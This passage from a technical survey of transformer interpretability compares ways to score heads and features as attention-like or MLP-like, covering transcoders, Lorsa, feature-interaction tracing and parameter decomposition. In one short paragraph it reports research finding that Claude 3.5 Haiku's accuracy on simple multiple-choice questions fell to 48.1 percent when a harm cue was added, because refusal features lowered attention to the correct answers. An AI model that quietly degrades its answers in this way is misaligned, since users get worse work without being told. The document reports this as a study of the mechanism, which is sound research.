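*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced a later score, Value Zeroing, which covers the whole layer, including the MLP. The paper also describes attention weights as a poor guide to a model's decisions, because other components of the layer affect how information mixes.

### Extending the measures to MLP layers

An MLP layer can change the proportions in which information from different tokens is mixed at a position, even though it moves no information between positions. Suppose one neuron receives an input of 2 that came from the current token, and another receives −2 that came from an earlier token. Before the activation function, the two tokens have equal weight. ReLU keeps the first input and sets the second to zero, so only the current token still has influence.

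Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended their method to measure this ("feed-forward" is another name for the MLP layer). The difficulty is that an activation function applied to a sum isn't the sum of the function applied to each part. They solved it with integrated gradients, a technique that adds up a function's slope along a straight path from zero to the actual input. If a neuron's total input is $a = \sum_j a_j$, with $a_j$ the part from position $j$, that position's share of the output is

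$$a_j \int_0^1 \sigma'(t a)\,dt = \frac{a_j}{a}\,\sigma(a)$$

as long as $\sigma(0) = 0$. This simply divides the neuron's output in proportion to its inputs.

They then mapped how much each position contributed to each other position, before and after the MLP layer, and computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two maps. The change, $1 - \rho$, averaged 0.21 across the layers of BERT-base and 0.15 across those of GPT-2. Normalisation changed the maps more, by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. The MLP layers often strengthened links between parts of a word or phrase, such as "soap" and "opera". The residual stream and normalisation tended to weaken these effects.

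A nonzero change here doesn't make an MLP layer attention-like, since earlier heads brought the information to the position.

No later measure seems to have become a standard successor to the mixing ratio or ALTI. Recent work more often reuses their main quantity, the size of what a head writes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used it for whole heads, and researchers at Anthropic now use it to choose pairs of tokens to study.

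### Heads with several behaviours

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe *HeadVis*, Anthropic's tool for exploring what an attention head does across a large body of text. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known for working out the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Using HeadVis, they found that it also attends from the second part of a year to the first (the model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and between the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

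To check whether these behaviours were different, the researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where it wrote the most, and reduced them to the few directions of greatest variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. This matched what the researchers saw in the text, though they treat this kind of check as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. They at first missed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which they discovered by trying every year in a fixed prompt.

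All three behaviours fetch information from an earlier token, so this head would be attention-like in each case. However, a score averaged over many texts can hide very different behaviours. For example, a head that gives its own position 0.95 of its attention on a tenth of tokens and 0.05 on the rest has an average share of only 0.14, even though it works almost entirely locally on that tenth. It would be better to find a head's separate behaviours first and score each one.

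Attention patterns can also mislead because they show which position a head attends to, but the vector there may contain much more than information about its token. Another head in the study attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features related to Zambia at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

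### Heads that memorise word sequences

Memorisation is usually considered a job for MLP layers, but Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the paper on the two-layer model, found that most of its heads mainly memorise common sequences of tokens. They studied the heads with the local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the model's loss low. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. The coefficient is

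$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, halving $\epsilon$ shrinks the range of allowed weights by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, the loss is flatter near its minimum and $\lambda = 1/4$. A higher coefficient means that specifying the weights takes more information. The "refined" version varies only one part of the model, such as a single head, and keeps the rest fixed. The researchers estimate it by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They can't check these estimates against the true values in a transformer, and they trust the ranking of heads more than the numbers.

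To find out what each of the 16 heads does, they replaced its output with its average and looked at the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. Eleven heads dealt mainly with "multigrams", common sequences such as "Associated Press" or "prevent ... from", whose tokens need not be adjacent. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more of these sequences. Heads that followed simpler rules, such as matching brackets or continuing a passage that had appeared before, had lower coefficients.

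Wang and colleagues don't use the labels attention-like and MLP-like, and their results don't show that these heads are MLP-like. Their model has no MLP layers, so its heads had to do most of the memorising. Recalling a memorised sequence can also require information from other positions. To predict "from" after "prevent him", a head must know the phrase and fetch "prevent" from an earlier position, which makes it attention-like. A head that memorised only which token tends to follow the current one would be MLP-like, and its current-token share would probably be close to 1.

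## Scores learned by a replacement model

Scoring a head's behaviours individually requires separating them first. Researchers often do this by training a second network, made of many small units that are easier to understand, to reproduce the output of one layer of the original model. For MLP layers, the usual replacement is a transcoder. It predicts the layer's output from its input using thousands of neuron-like units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads and writes at a single token position, so it is MLP-like by construction.

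Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues extended transcoders to attention in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update that Anthropic's interpretability team published in April 2025. They described "multi-token transcoders", whose features can also carry information between positions, and called some of those features "fully MLP-like". This is the most explicit use of the label so far, but they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

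They had first tried to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads to copy the original layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but they couldn't get the training to work well. A multi-token transcoder has an easier task because it reuses the original layer's attention patterns.

### Encoder, head loadings and decoder

A multi-token transcoder takes in the vector $x_j$ at every position of a text, as the original layer receives it. Each feature $c$ has an encoder, which works at each position separately. The encoder computes the inner product of $x_j$ with a read direction $e_c$, adds a constant and applies ReLU:

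$$f_{c,j} = \text{ReLU}(e_c \cdot x_j + b_c)$$

The feature then moves this activation between positions. It has no queries or keys of its own. Instead it has a head loading vector, which contains one learned number $\ell_{c,h}$ for each head in the original layer and one more, $\ell_{c,0}$, for an "identity pattern" in which every position attends only to itself. These numbers define the feature's own attention pattern:

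$$P^c_{ij} = \ell_{c,0}\,I_{ij} + \sum_h \ell_{c,h} A^h_{ij}$$

Here $A^h$ is the pattern of head $h$ on the current text, and $I_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Loadings can be negative, and they are the same for every text, although the patterns they multiply change with the text.

Finally, the decoder adds up the activation that arrives at position $i$ and writes it in one direction, $d_c$. The transcoder's prediction is the sum over all features (leaving out a constant):

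$$g_{c,i} = \sum_{j \le i} P^c_{ij} f_{c,j}, \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_c g_{c,i}\, d_c$$

In the text "red car", a feature might have activation 2 at "red" and 0 at "car". If one head has an attention weight of 0.7 from "car" to "red", and the feature's loading on that head is 1.5, the head carries an activation of $1.5 \times 0.7 \times 2 = 2.1$ to "car".

If every loading except the identity loading is zero, the feature's output is

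$$\ell_{c,0}\,\text{ReLU}(e_c \cdot x_i + b_c)\, d_c$$

which is the formula for a single neuron in an MLP layer. Jermyn and colleagues included the identity pattern partly for this reason, so that one network could learn both kinds of computation and even combine them in a single feature.

Training minimises the squared error between the prediction and the target, plus two penalties. One grows with the features' activations and keeps most activations at zero. The other, usually much weaker, applies when the encoder's result before ReLU is negative and keeps features from getting stuck at zero on every input. Jermyn and colleagues mention no penalty on the loadings, which matters when turning the loadings into a score.

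### Features that attend only to the present token

These transcoders, with 100,000 features, were trained on an 18-layer transformer, one layer at a time. Many features had readable attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of mostly 1s, or the place where repetitive code first breaks its pattern.

They used two different training targets. When the target was the full residual stream after the layer, many features attended only to the present token. They called these features fully MLP-like because they don't move information. When the target was only the attention layer's output, there were many fewer such features, but some remained, which they took as a sign that attention heads do some purely local computation. They gave no counts for either target.

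The first result is limited evidence about what the layer computes. The residual stream after a layer is the sum of the vector that was already there, the output of the heads and the output of the MLP layer, and a feature with only an identity loading could be reproducing any of these. Many such features may only carry the earlier vector forward, which a transcoder has to do to predict the whole residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues found that most of a BERT attention block's output comes from the same position, which suggests that a large share of the features could be doing this. The label "MLP-like" still fits these features because they use only information at their own position, but what they reproduce need not come from an MLP layer.

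The second result is better evidence because the target contains only what the heads wrote. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version that has much sparser attention, and one of its examples is consistent with that result. On a prompt about John, Emma and a pen, several heads in the sparse version were almost inactive, but some still had diagonal patterns. This is only one prompt, and a diagonal pattern doesn't show how much a head wrote.

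A local feature could also turn up because the transcoder learns to match the heads' output but doesn't have to produce it in the same way. For example, if a head copies information about "San" to "Francisco", a feature that reads only "Francisco" could predict the head's output quite well, because "San" usually comes before "Francisco". The feature would look MLP-like because it moves no information between positions, even though the head it imitates is attention-like. Jermyn and colleagues note elsewhere in the update that the vector at one position doesn't fully predict an attention layer's output, but it could still predict part of it. The features that remained are therefore probably a mixture of ones that imitate truly local computation and ones that use this kind of shortcut, in unknown proportions.

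### Turning the loadings into a score

Jermyn and colleagues didn't reduce the loadings to a single number. A simple way to do it, offered here only as an illustration, is the identity share:

$$\text{identity share} = \frac{|\ell_{c,0}|}{|\ell_{c,0}| + \sum_h |\ell_{c,h}|}$$

The share ranges from 0, when the feature uses only the heads, to 1, when it uses only the identity pattern. A feature with loadings of 0.8 on the identity pattern and 0.1 and −0.1 on two heads has a share of $0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8$. The table compares this feature with three others.

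| Feature | Identity loading | Head loadings | Identity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly local | 0.8 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Present token minus previous token | 1 | −1 on a previous-token head | 0.5 |
| Present token plus previous token | 1 | 1 on a previous-token head | 0.5 |
| Present token, through a head | 0 | 1 on a head that attends to its own position | 0 |

The second row matches a pattern that Jermyn and colleagues often saw, in which a feature attends positively to the present token and negatively to the previous one. They weren't sure what these features were for, but suggested that they might work like edge detectors in vision, which respond where an image changes. If the feature's activations at four consecutive positions are 0, 2, 2 and 0, its outputs at the last three are 2, 0 and −2, so it marks where a run of active tokens starts and ends. The feature in the third row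 has the same share, but it adds up what the two tokens have in common. A share of 0.5 doesn't mean that either feature is half of an MLP neuron.

The share in the last row is wrong. The head attends to the current token, so the feature works locally, but the identity share counts the head's loading as movement. More seriously, the share can be arbitrary. In a layer with a nearly diagonal head, like L0H3 in GPT-2 small, the head's pattern and the identity pattern are almost interchangeable. A feature could put a loading of 1 on either pattern, or 0.5 on both, with almost the same output. Its identity share would be 0, 1 or 0.5, depending on where training happened to put the loading. With no penalty on the loadings, little in the training would favour one solution over another.

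The fix is to score the pattern that results from the loadings instead of the loadings themselves. At position $i$, the share of moved activation that started there is

$$\frac{|P^c_{ii}\, f_{c,i}|}{\sum_{j \le i} |P^c_{ij}\, f_{c,j}|}$$

This score combines the current-token attention share with the weighting by values, and is simpler to apply here than to a whole head because all of a feature's output points in one direction. If the head in the last row gives 0.95 of its attention to the current token, and the feature is equally active everywhere, the new score is 0.95 instead of 0. The first row's score would also rise, from 0.8 to 1, if its two small loadings fell on heads with the same attention pattern, because they would cancel exactly and leave the feature completely local.

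The new score also varies by position, as it should. For the feature that subtracts the previous token, it is 1 at the second of the four positions, 0.5 at the third and 0 at the fourth. The score of 1 is too high, because the feature's output at the second position is 2 only when the previous token doesn't activate it. If the previous token had activated it, the output would be 0. A score based on contributions doesn't count an inactive token, even when its inactivity affects the output.

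### One head or several

To test whether single heads carry the features, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only the head with its largest loading. At the same error, this version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between unrelated tokens.

They treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, meaning one behaviour spread over several heads. He and colleagues found that some of their narrow heads in Pythia draw on several original heads, which seems to fit. However, besides being unable to combine heads, the single-head version can't subtract the previous token from the present one, because each feature has only one loading. Jermyn and colleagues describe that subtraction as a common pattern, so its loss may explain some of the gap.

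A year later, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they suspected some behaviours are spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also pointed out that a head can do several unrelated jobs without superposition because it can write each job's result in a different direction, whereas a neuron has only one output direction. This is a good reason to score features instead of heads, even if superposition turns out to be rare.

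In a related experiment, the researchers tested whether they could find the features first and then work out how the heads move them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's vectors, then a separate decoder that moved its features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary transcoder. The combined network did somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, and about the same or much worse everywhere else. The researchers concluded that what the heads move and where they move it are probably linked. If so, a feature found without reference to attention may be a poor thing to label, since the model might move part of it and use the rest where it is.

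### Clusters of features with similar loadings

Features with similar head loadings form interpretable groups. The clearest group consists of induction features, which continue a passage that appeared earlier. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and copies it. These features rely mainly on heads already known for induction, and several often have almost identical loadings. Other groups seem related to the current token's position in a sentence or clause, delimiter prediction, and induction in code.

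Features in one group have roughly the same attention pattern, so they must differ in what they move. Each feature in a multi-token transcoder writes in a single direction, so Jermyn and colleagues used the number of features in a group to estimate how much information that attention behaviour carries. Completing "prevent ... from" might need just one direction, while induction has to be able to copy almost anything, so they expected many small groups and a few large ones. They clustered the loading vectors with k-means, trying a very wide range for the number of clusters. Each time, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between small and large. There seems to be a continuum from narrow behaviours to broad ones.

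Members of a tight cluster have similar identity shares, so one could label the cluster as a whole. But the clusters reflect only how features move information, not what they read or write. Features with only an identity loading would all fall into the same cluster, even if one detected French and another detected closing brackets. Such a cluster contains all the local features the transcoder learned in that layer. Its members don't form a mechanism, unlike those of a cluster of weight subcomponents, which are supposed to carry out one computation together.

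Having one output direction per feature also distorts any count of attention-like and MLP-like features. Luger and colleagues explain that it splits a behaviour such as induction into many learned features that might be easier to understand as one. A layer with 900 attention-like features and 100 MLP-like ones could therefore contain just a few attention-like mechanisms.

### What a single layer leaves out

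Jermyn and colleagues trained each transcoder on one layer, but the model may spread a behaviour over several. To test this, they trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, one on those in layer 10, and one on both layers together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones for the same error, which they considered significant evidence that attention behaviours cross layers. But some saving would be likely anyway, because both layers read from the same residual stream and often receive the same information. When they grouped the joint autoencoder's features by how strongly each head carried them, the cluster sizes again followed a power law.

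The other big restriction is that the transcoder takes the attention patterns as given. The loadings show which heads' patterns a feature uses, but not why those heads attended where they did. Queries and keys affect only the patterns, so the method gives no information about them.

Jermyn and colleagues separately worked on a method that represents a head's attention scores as a sum of matched pairs of query and key features. When each feature could read only one direction, the method didn't reproduce the real attention patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, no matter how many others they added. Some of the induction features were surprisingly specific, such as one for repeated syllables starting with C or K.

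### Learning new attention patterns

He and colleagues' replacement, Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), learns its own queries and keys. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each replacement layer has about 32,000 heads in place of the original 32, and 128 of them are active at each token. Like features in a multi-token transcoder, each head writes in one direction. Its activation is a plain sum over positions,

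$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is now a single number. He and colleagues call the terms of this sum the "z pattern" and use it to see which tokens a head's activation came from. It could also provide a score, namely the size of the term for the head's own position divided by the total size of all the terms. This is the same ratio as the corrected share for multi-token transcoders. Lorsa has no identity pattern, so local work has to show up as attention to the current position, and the ambiguity between an identity pattern and a diagonal head disappears.

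On the prompt "36+62=", for example, the z patterns show six heads that bring the two operands to the final position, three for each. Of the three heads for 36, one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. All six heads are clearly attention-like, but besides moving information, each responds only to numbers with a particular property. Attention-like heads can therefore do processing that one would normally expect of an MLP layer.

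Some Lorsa heads attend only to the marker at the start of every text. These heads would score 0 for own-position work even though they bring in no information about the text, so this score needs the same correction for constant values as the measures based on raw attention.

Groups of heads in Lorsa share their query and key weights (64 heads to a group in the Pythia replacement), because performance fell when each head's query and key had few dimensions. The heads in a group have the same attention pattern, so it isn't clear that one can understand them independently. Most of the learned heads were inactive despite attempts to tune the training. A z pattern describes the replacement and may not describe the original layer.

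### Tracing attention through feature interactions

In July 2025, another Anthropic group studied why heads attend where they do. It started from circuit tracing, which produces a graph of how features influence one another on a single prompt. The standard version replaces only the MLP layers and keeps the model's own attention, as Barez and colleagues describe. Its graph might show that "Sally" at one position led the model to say "Sally" at another, but not why a head attended to the first position.

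Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each vector is approximately a sum of features. If feature $a$ has direction $w_a$ and activation $\alpha_{a,i}$ at position $i$, an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at each end:

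$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \alpha_{a,i}\,\alpha_{b,j}\,(W_Q w_a)\cdot(W_K w_b)$$

Constant terms and the autoencoders' errors make up the rest. Chen and colleagues use the same split in Unpack, except that their parts are the outputs of earlier components instead of features. Sorting the pairs by size shows what caused a head to attend to a position.

They also measured how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ is

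$$\alpha_{s,j}\,\alpha_{t,i}\,(w_t \cdot W_O^h W_V^h w_s)\,A^h_{ij}$$

These numbers are also called head loadings, but they are specific to one edge on one prompt, while each feature of a multi-token transcoder has fixed loadings.

This method is useful for labelling because it divides each edge into parts that pass through attention, through the MLP layer and through the residual stream unchanged. Between different positions, all of the influence goes through attention. Within one position, the attention part measures what the heads do with information that is already there. Summing this part over many prompts would show how much a layer's heads process information within a position, and would do so more directly than counting features with an identity loading. This would be a new use of the method. The MLP part depends heavily on the prompt, because the method approximates a nonlinear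 layer around one particular input.

Kamath and colleagues considered multi-token transcoders for their graphs but chose residual-stream autoencoders. They did so because replacing the attention outputs makes errors build up from layer to layer, and the resulting graphs attributed too much to those errors.

#### Where the information is in the pattern

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and another set attends when they don't. Both sets read fairly generic features at "banana", but the first writes a feature for plausible properties and the second writes one for mismatched statements. Later layers turn these features into "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color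 and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The researchers then changed the input to the queries of both sets, adding "red" and subtracting "yellow". The first set reduced its attention to "banana", the second increased it, and the answer changed to "No". This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern alone, because the researchers predicted the effect and then produced it.

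The heads here are attention-like, but much of their contribution comes from whether they attend. A score based only on the values they carry would show little difference between the yellow and red prompts. A multi-token transcoder would probably give the right label, since its features would have loadings on these heads, but it takes the attention patterns as given, so the comparison between color and fruit within those patterns would stay hidden.

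Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give another example with the same model. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Harm features in the keys interacted with refusal features in the queries, which lowered attention to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature on the query side raised accuracy to 93 percent.

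That refusal feature is hard to classify from its content alone. Its effect through these heads depends on what the keys at the options contain, so the effect is attention-like under the definition used so far, even though the feature is present at the position where the model answers.

#### What the interactions miss

Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores before softmax makes the positions compete, so a head may attend to a word mainly because every other word scored lower. Their method gives the scores for the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. Other heads can also compensate for a change. In an experiment on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", they removed features for the names of aunts and uncles from the keys of some heads, and the model gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally". To get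 this effect they had to change between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' patterns fixed. An experimenter who changed only one head might wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

More recent tools combine these methods. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B in which transcoders replace the MLP layers and Lorsa heads replace the attention layers. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that made it attend from one position to another. The graphs show Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. The shape shows only which type of layer a component replaces, so a Lorsa head that reads only its own position is still a triangle. To find out whether a Lorsa head is attention-like,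 a user has to look at its z pattern.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between the two training targets and published the counts, which would be the obvious next step for the "fully MLP-like" features. Anthropic may not do this soon. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted much of its effort from breaking models into interpretable components to research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months.

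## Scores for pieces of weight matrices

A multi-token transcoder or a Lorsa layer is a second network trained to imitate part of the original model, so a label that fits one of its units may not fit the original layer. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the model's own weight matrices into subcomponents. Parameter decomposition methods measure much of what one would need to label a subcomponent attention-like or MLP-like, such as where in a text it matters and which other subcomponents it works with, though nobody designed them for this purpose.

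### How SPD finds subcomponents

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, gave every component its own value for every weight in the network. Each component therefore took up as much memory as the network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input would use. In Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), Bushnaq and colleagues replaced these components with rank-one pieces of single matrices and let training determine how many each input needs.

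Each subcomponent $c$ has a read direction $r_c$, a write direction $u_c$ and a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. At each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number $m_c$ that lies between its causal importance and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c r_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,\rho_c$$

Here $\rho_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $g_c = 0.3$ and $\rho_c = 0.5$, the multiplier is 0.65. The network with these altered matrices must still produce nearly the original output. Because the random numbers change at every step, a subcomponent can keep a low importance only if removing it, in many combinations with others, leaves the output nearly unchanged.

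The full training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} + \beta_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The second measures how far the altered network's output is from the original output. The third does the same with only one layer altered at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last penalises every causal importance above zero. Without this penalty, training could set all the importances to 1 and reproduce the model perfectly, but we would learn nothing about it. Splitting one important subcomponent into two wouldn't reduce the penalty, because the network would need both halves, so both would have an importance near 1.

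In SPD, a very small network predicts each subcomponent's importance from a single number, the inner product $r_c \cdot z$ of its read direction with the matrix's input. This worked on the toy models in the paper, which don't process sequences. With the same method in a language model, a subcomponent's importance at one position could depend on other positions only through information that earlier layers had already moved there.

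One objection to SPD is that it can only find a basis for a matrix, with one piece for each independent input direction, or leave the matrix whole. The argument is that SPD decomposes one matrix at a time, and a matrix is just a linear map. One toy test seems to fit this. The network had to handle 100 inputs with 50 neurons, and SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per input, but didn't split the matrix leading out of them.

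SPD's defenders reply that it scores a piece by its effect on the network's final output, which also depends on the nonlinear functions after the matrix. If a ReLU follows, for example, different inputs can use different parts of the matrix, and SPD can separate them. If the network applies one linear map to everything, a single block is the correct answer. That may well be true of the matrix leading out of an MLP layer, since reading out many results separately can add a lot of noise. Critics doubt that real networks work this way. None of SPD's toy models directly showed a matrix splitting into more pieces than it has dimensions, so they couldn't settle the question.

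The objection also applies to attention. Queries and keys go through a softmax, so different texts can easily use different parts of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. But for a fixed attention pattern, everything from the value matrix to the residual stream is linear.

### Causal importance in a toy induction model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts SPD to transformers. It illustrates what SPD would miss with the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If "bank" has the same vector in both places, an importance function that takes one token at a time as input must give a subcomponent the same score at both. But the position of "manager" may attend to only one of them, and a value subcomponent matters only at positions that some position attends to. The paper's importance function therefore starts with its own small attention layer, so that its scores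 can depend on other tokens.

The test used an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head in each. Each training text was a random sequence of tokens with a special marker placed once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that came after the first marker. To do this, it has to record, at the position after the first marker, that the token there follows a marker. At the final marker, it then has to find that token and copy it. This is a simple form of induction.

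The table gives the average number of causally important subcomponents for each matrix at each kind of position.

| Matrix | First marker | Token after it | Final marker | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| First layer, key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 |
| First layer, value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second layer, key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
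| Second layer, value | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 |

In each layer, the query subcomponent is important at the position that receives information, while the key and value subcomponents are important at the position that supplies it. If a mechanism worked on a single position, all of its subcomponents would be important at that position. Subcomponents that are important at different positions could therefore be a sign that a mechanism is attention-like, although Christensen and Smith don't use this test. The sign would be easy to read only in a simple model like this one, because in real text many mechanisms run at once and nearly every position both sends and receives information.

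Five of the six matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The value matrix of the second layer used 11, about five at a time, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. There are 462 ways to choose five subcomponents out of 11, enough for each token to have its own set. The key subcomponent of the first layer seems to match each token with the position after it. Removing the position information from the query reduced the attention weight on the first marker from 1.0 to 0.09.

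The decomposition's attention pattern almost matched the original's in the second layer, with a divergence of 0.002, but not in the first, where the divergence was 0.385. The loss depended only on the prediction at the last position, so the first layer could probably attend differently at other positions without increasing the loss.

They also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on Bryant's name, at "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other's. These three subcomponents are MLP-like in both location and function, since they process a name at its own position, and attention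 must then carry the result to the end of the sentence.

Christensen and Smith warn that counting subcomponents in attention layers can be misleading. If a head has no active query or key subcomponents on some input, all its attention scores are zero. Softmax then spreads the attention evenly over all the available positions, so the head still moves information. Zero causal importance in the query and key matrices therefore doesn't mean that a head works locally.

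### VPD and a real language model

The decomposition of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model used a later method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Bushnaq and colleagues kept SPD's random multipliers but added a search for the multipliers that damage the output most. The search helps when two subcomponents cancel each other. Both should count as important, because removing only one ruins the output even though removing both leaves it unchanged. Random multipliers may not produce such cases often enough.

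VPD's loss has five terms. Two measure how much the output changes, one under random multipliers and the other under adversarial ones. A third penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The method also keeps this difference as an extra piece that training must be able to remove. The other two penalise causal importance, and one of these puts extra weight on subcomponents that are important on many tokens, to break up those that combine unrelated jobs. Some decompositions still showed signs of subcomponents that did one job when $r_c \cdot z$ was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. Such a subcomponent could be attention-like in one job and MLP-like in the other.

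Keeping only the decomposition's subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly its loss after 12 percent of training. The output is fairly robust to 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but not to 160.

The number of subcomponents used depends little on how many the researchers allow, which is an advantage for labelling. They trained four versions with between half and four times the capacity of the main one, and each used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a different threshold.) Transcoders of the same model used nearly all their features at every size, so any count of their attention-like and MLP-like features depends partly on the number of features chosen before training.

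Layer 1's attention matrices contain 15 active query subcomponents, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output. Many respond to inputs that are easy to describe. One value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", another to words about time and place, and one key subcomponent responds only to line breaks and the marker that ends a text. So VPD does split these matrices, which answers part of the objection to SPD. But 226 is fewer than the value matrix's 768 dimensions, so this layer doesn't show that the method can find more subcomponents than dimensions.

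### Why the location label says little

A query subcomponent and a matching key subcomponent together determine which source position the head attends to, but they don't carry content from it. A value subcomponent reads content at the source, and an output subcomponent determines what the head writes at the destination. Attention-like behaviour therefore normally involves at least four subcomponents, one from each matrix.

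The same four-part arrangement can also be MLP-like, as in Huben and Morris's attention head that computes a neuron. So the location label "query" indicates which of the four parts a subcomponent can play, but not whether the mechanism moves information.

In VPD, the location label doesn't identify a head, because Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed each attention matrix with all six of its heads together. A subcomponent's write direction $u_c$ therefore has one block $u_c^h$ for each head $h$. Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have nonzero weights in every head. The researchers call this weak evidence that computations are spread across heads, since a weight can be nonzero without having any effect.

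### Two measures of how queries and keys interact

VPD splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents to show which ones work together. It does this by splitting the weights, while Unpack and Anthropic's feature interactions split the vectors that reach a head. The model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so how well a pair matches depends on the offset $\tau = i - j$ between the destination position $i$ and the source position $j$.

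For a query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $c'$, the data-dependent interaction strength in head $h$ is

$$D^h_{cc'}(i,j) = (r_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h\big)\,(r_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that offset. The first factor is how strongly the query subcomponent responds at position $i$, and the last is how strongly the key subcomponent responds at position $j$. The middle factor measures how well they match in that head. Adding up all the pairs gives the head's attention score, apart from a constant scaling factor and the small part of the weights that the decomposition misses.

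Suppose the two responses are 2 and 3, and the match is 0.5 at an offset of 1 and −0.1 at an offset of 6. The pair then adds 3 to the score of the previous token and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the token six positions back.

The static interaction strength leaves out the particular text:

$$S^h_{cc'}(\tau) = s_c\, s_{c'}\,\lVert r_c\rVert\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h\big)\,\lVert r_{c'}\rVert$$

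The norms put all subcomponents on the same scale. The signs $s_c$ and $s_{c'}$ are +1 or −1, depending on whether a subcomponent's response is usually positive or negative on the tokens where it is important. They are the only quantities here that come from data. Since each head has its own softmax, the researchers also subtract the head's average strength and divide by its standard deviation before comparing heads.

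An offset of 0 is the position itself, so a pair whose static strength peaks there pushes the head towards local computation. But this is limited evidence, because the other pairs in the head also affect the scores, and the softmax output for each position depends on the scores at all positions.

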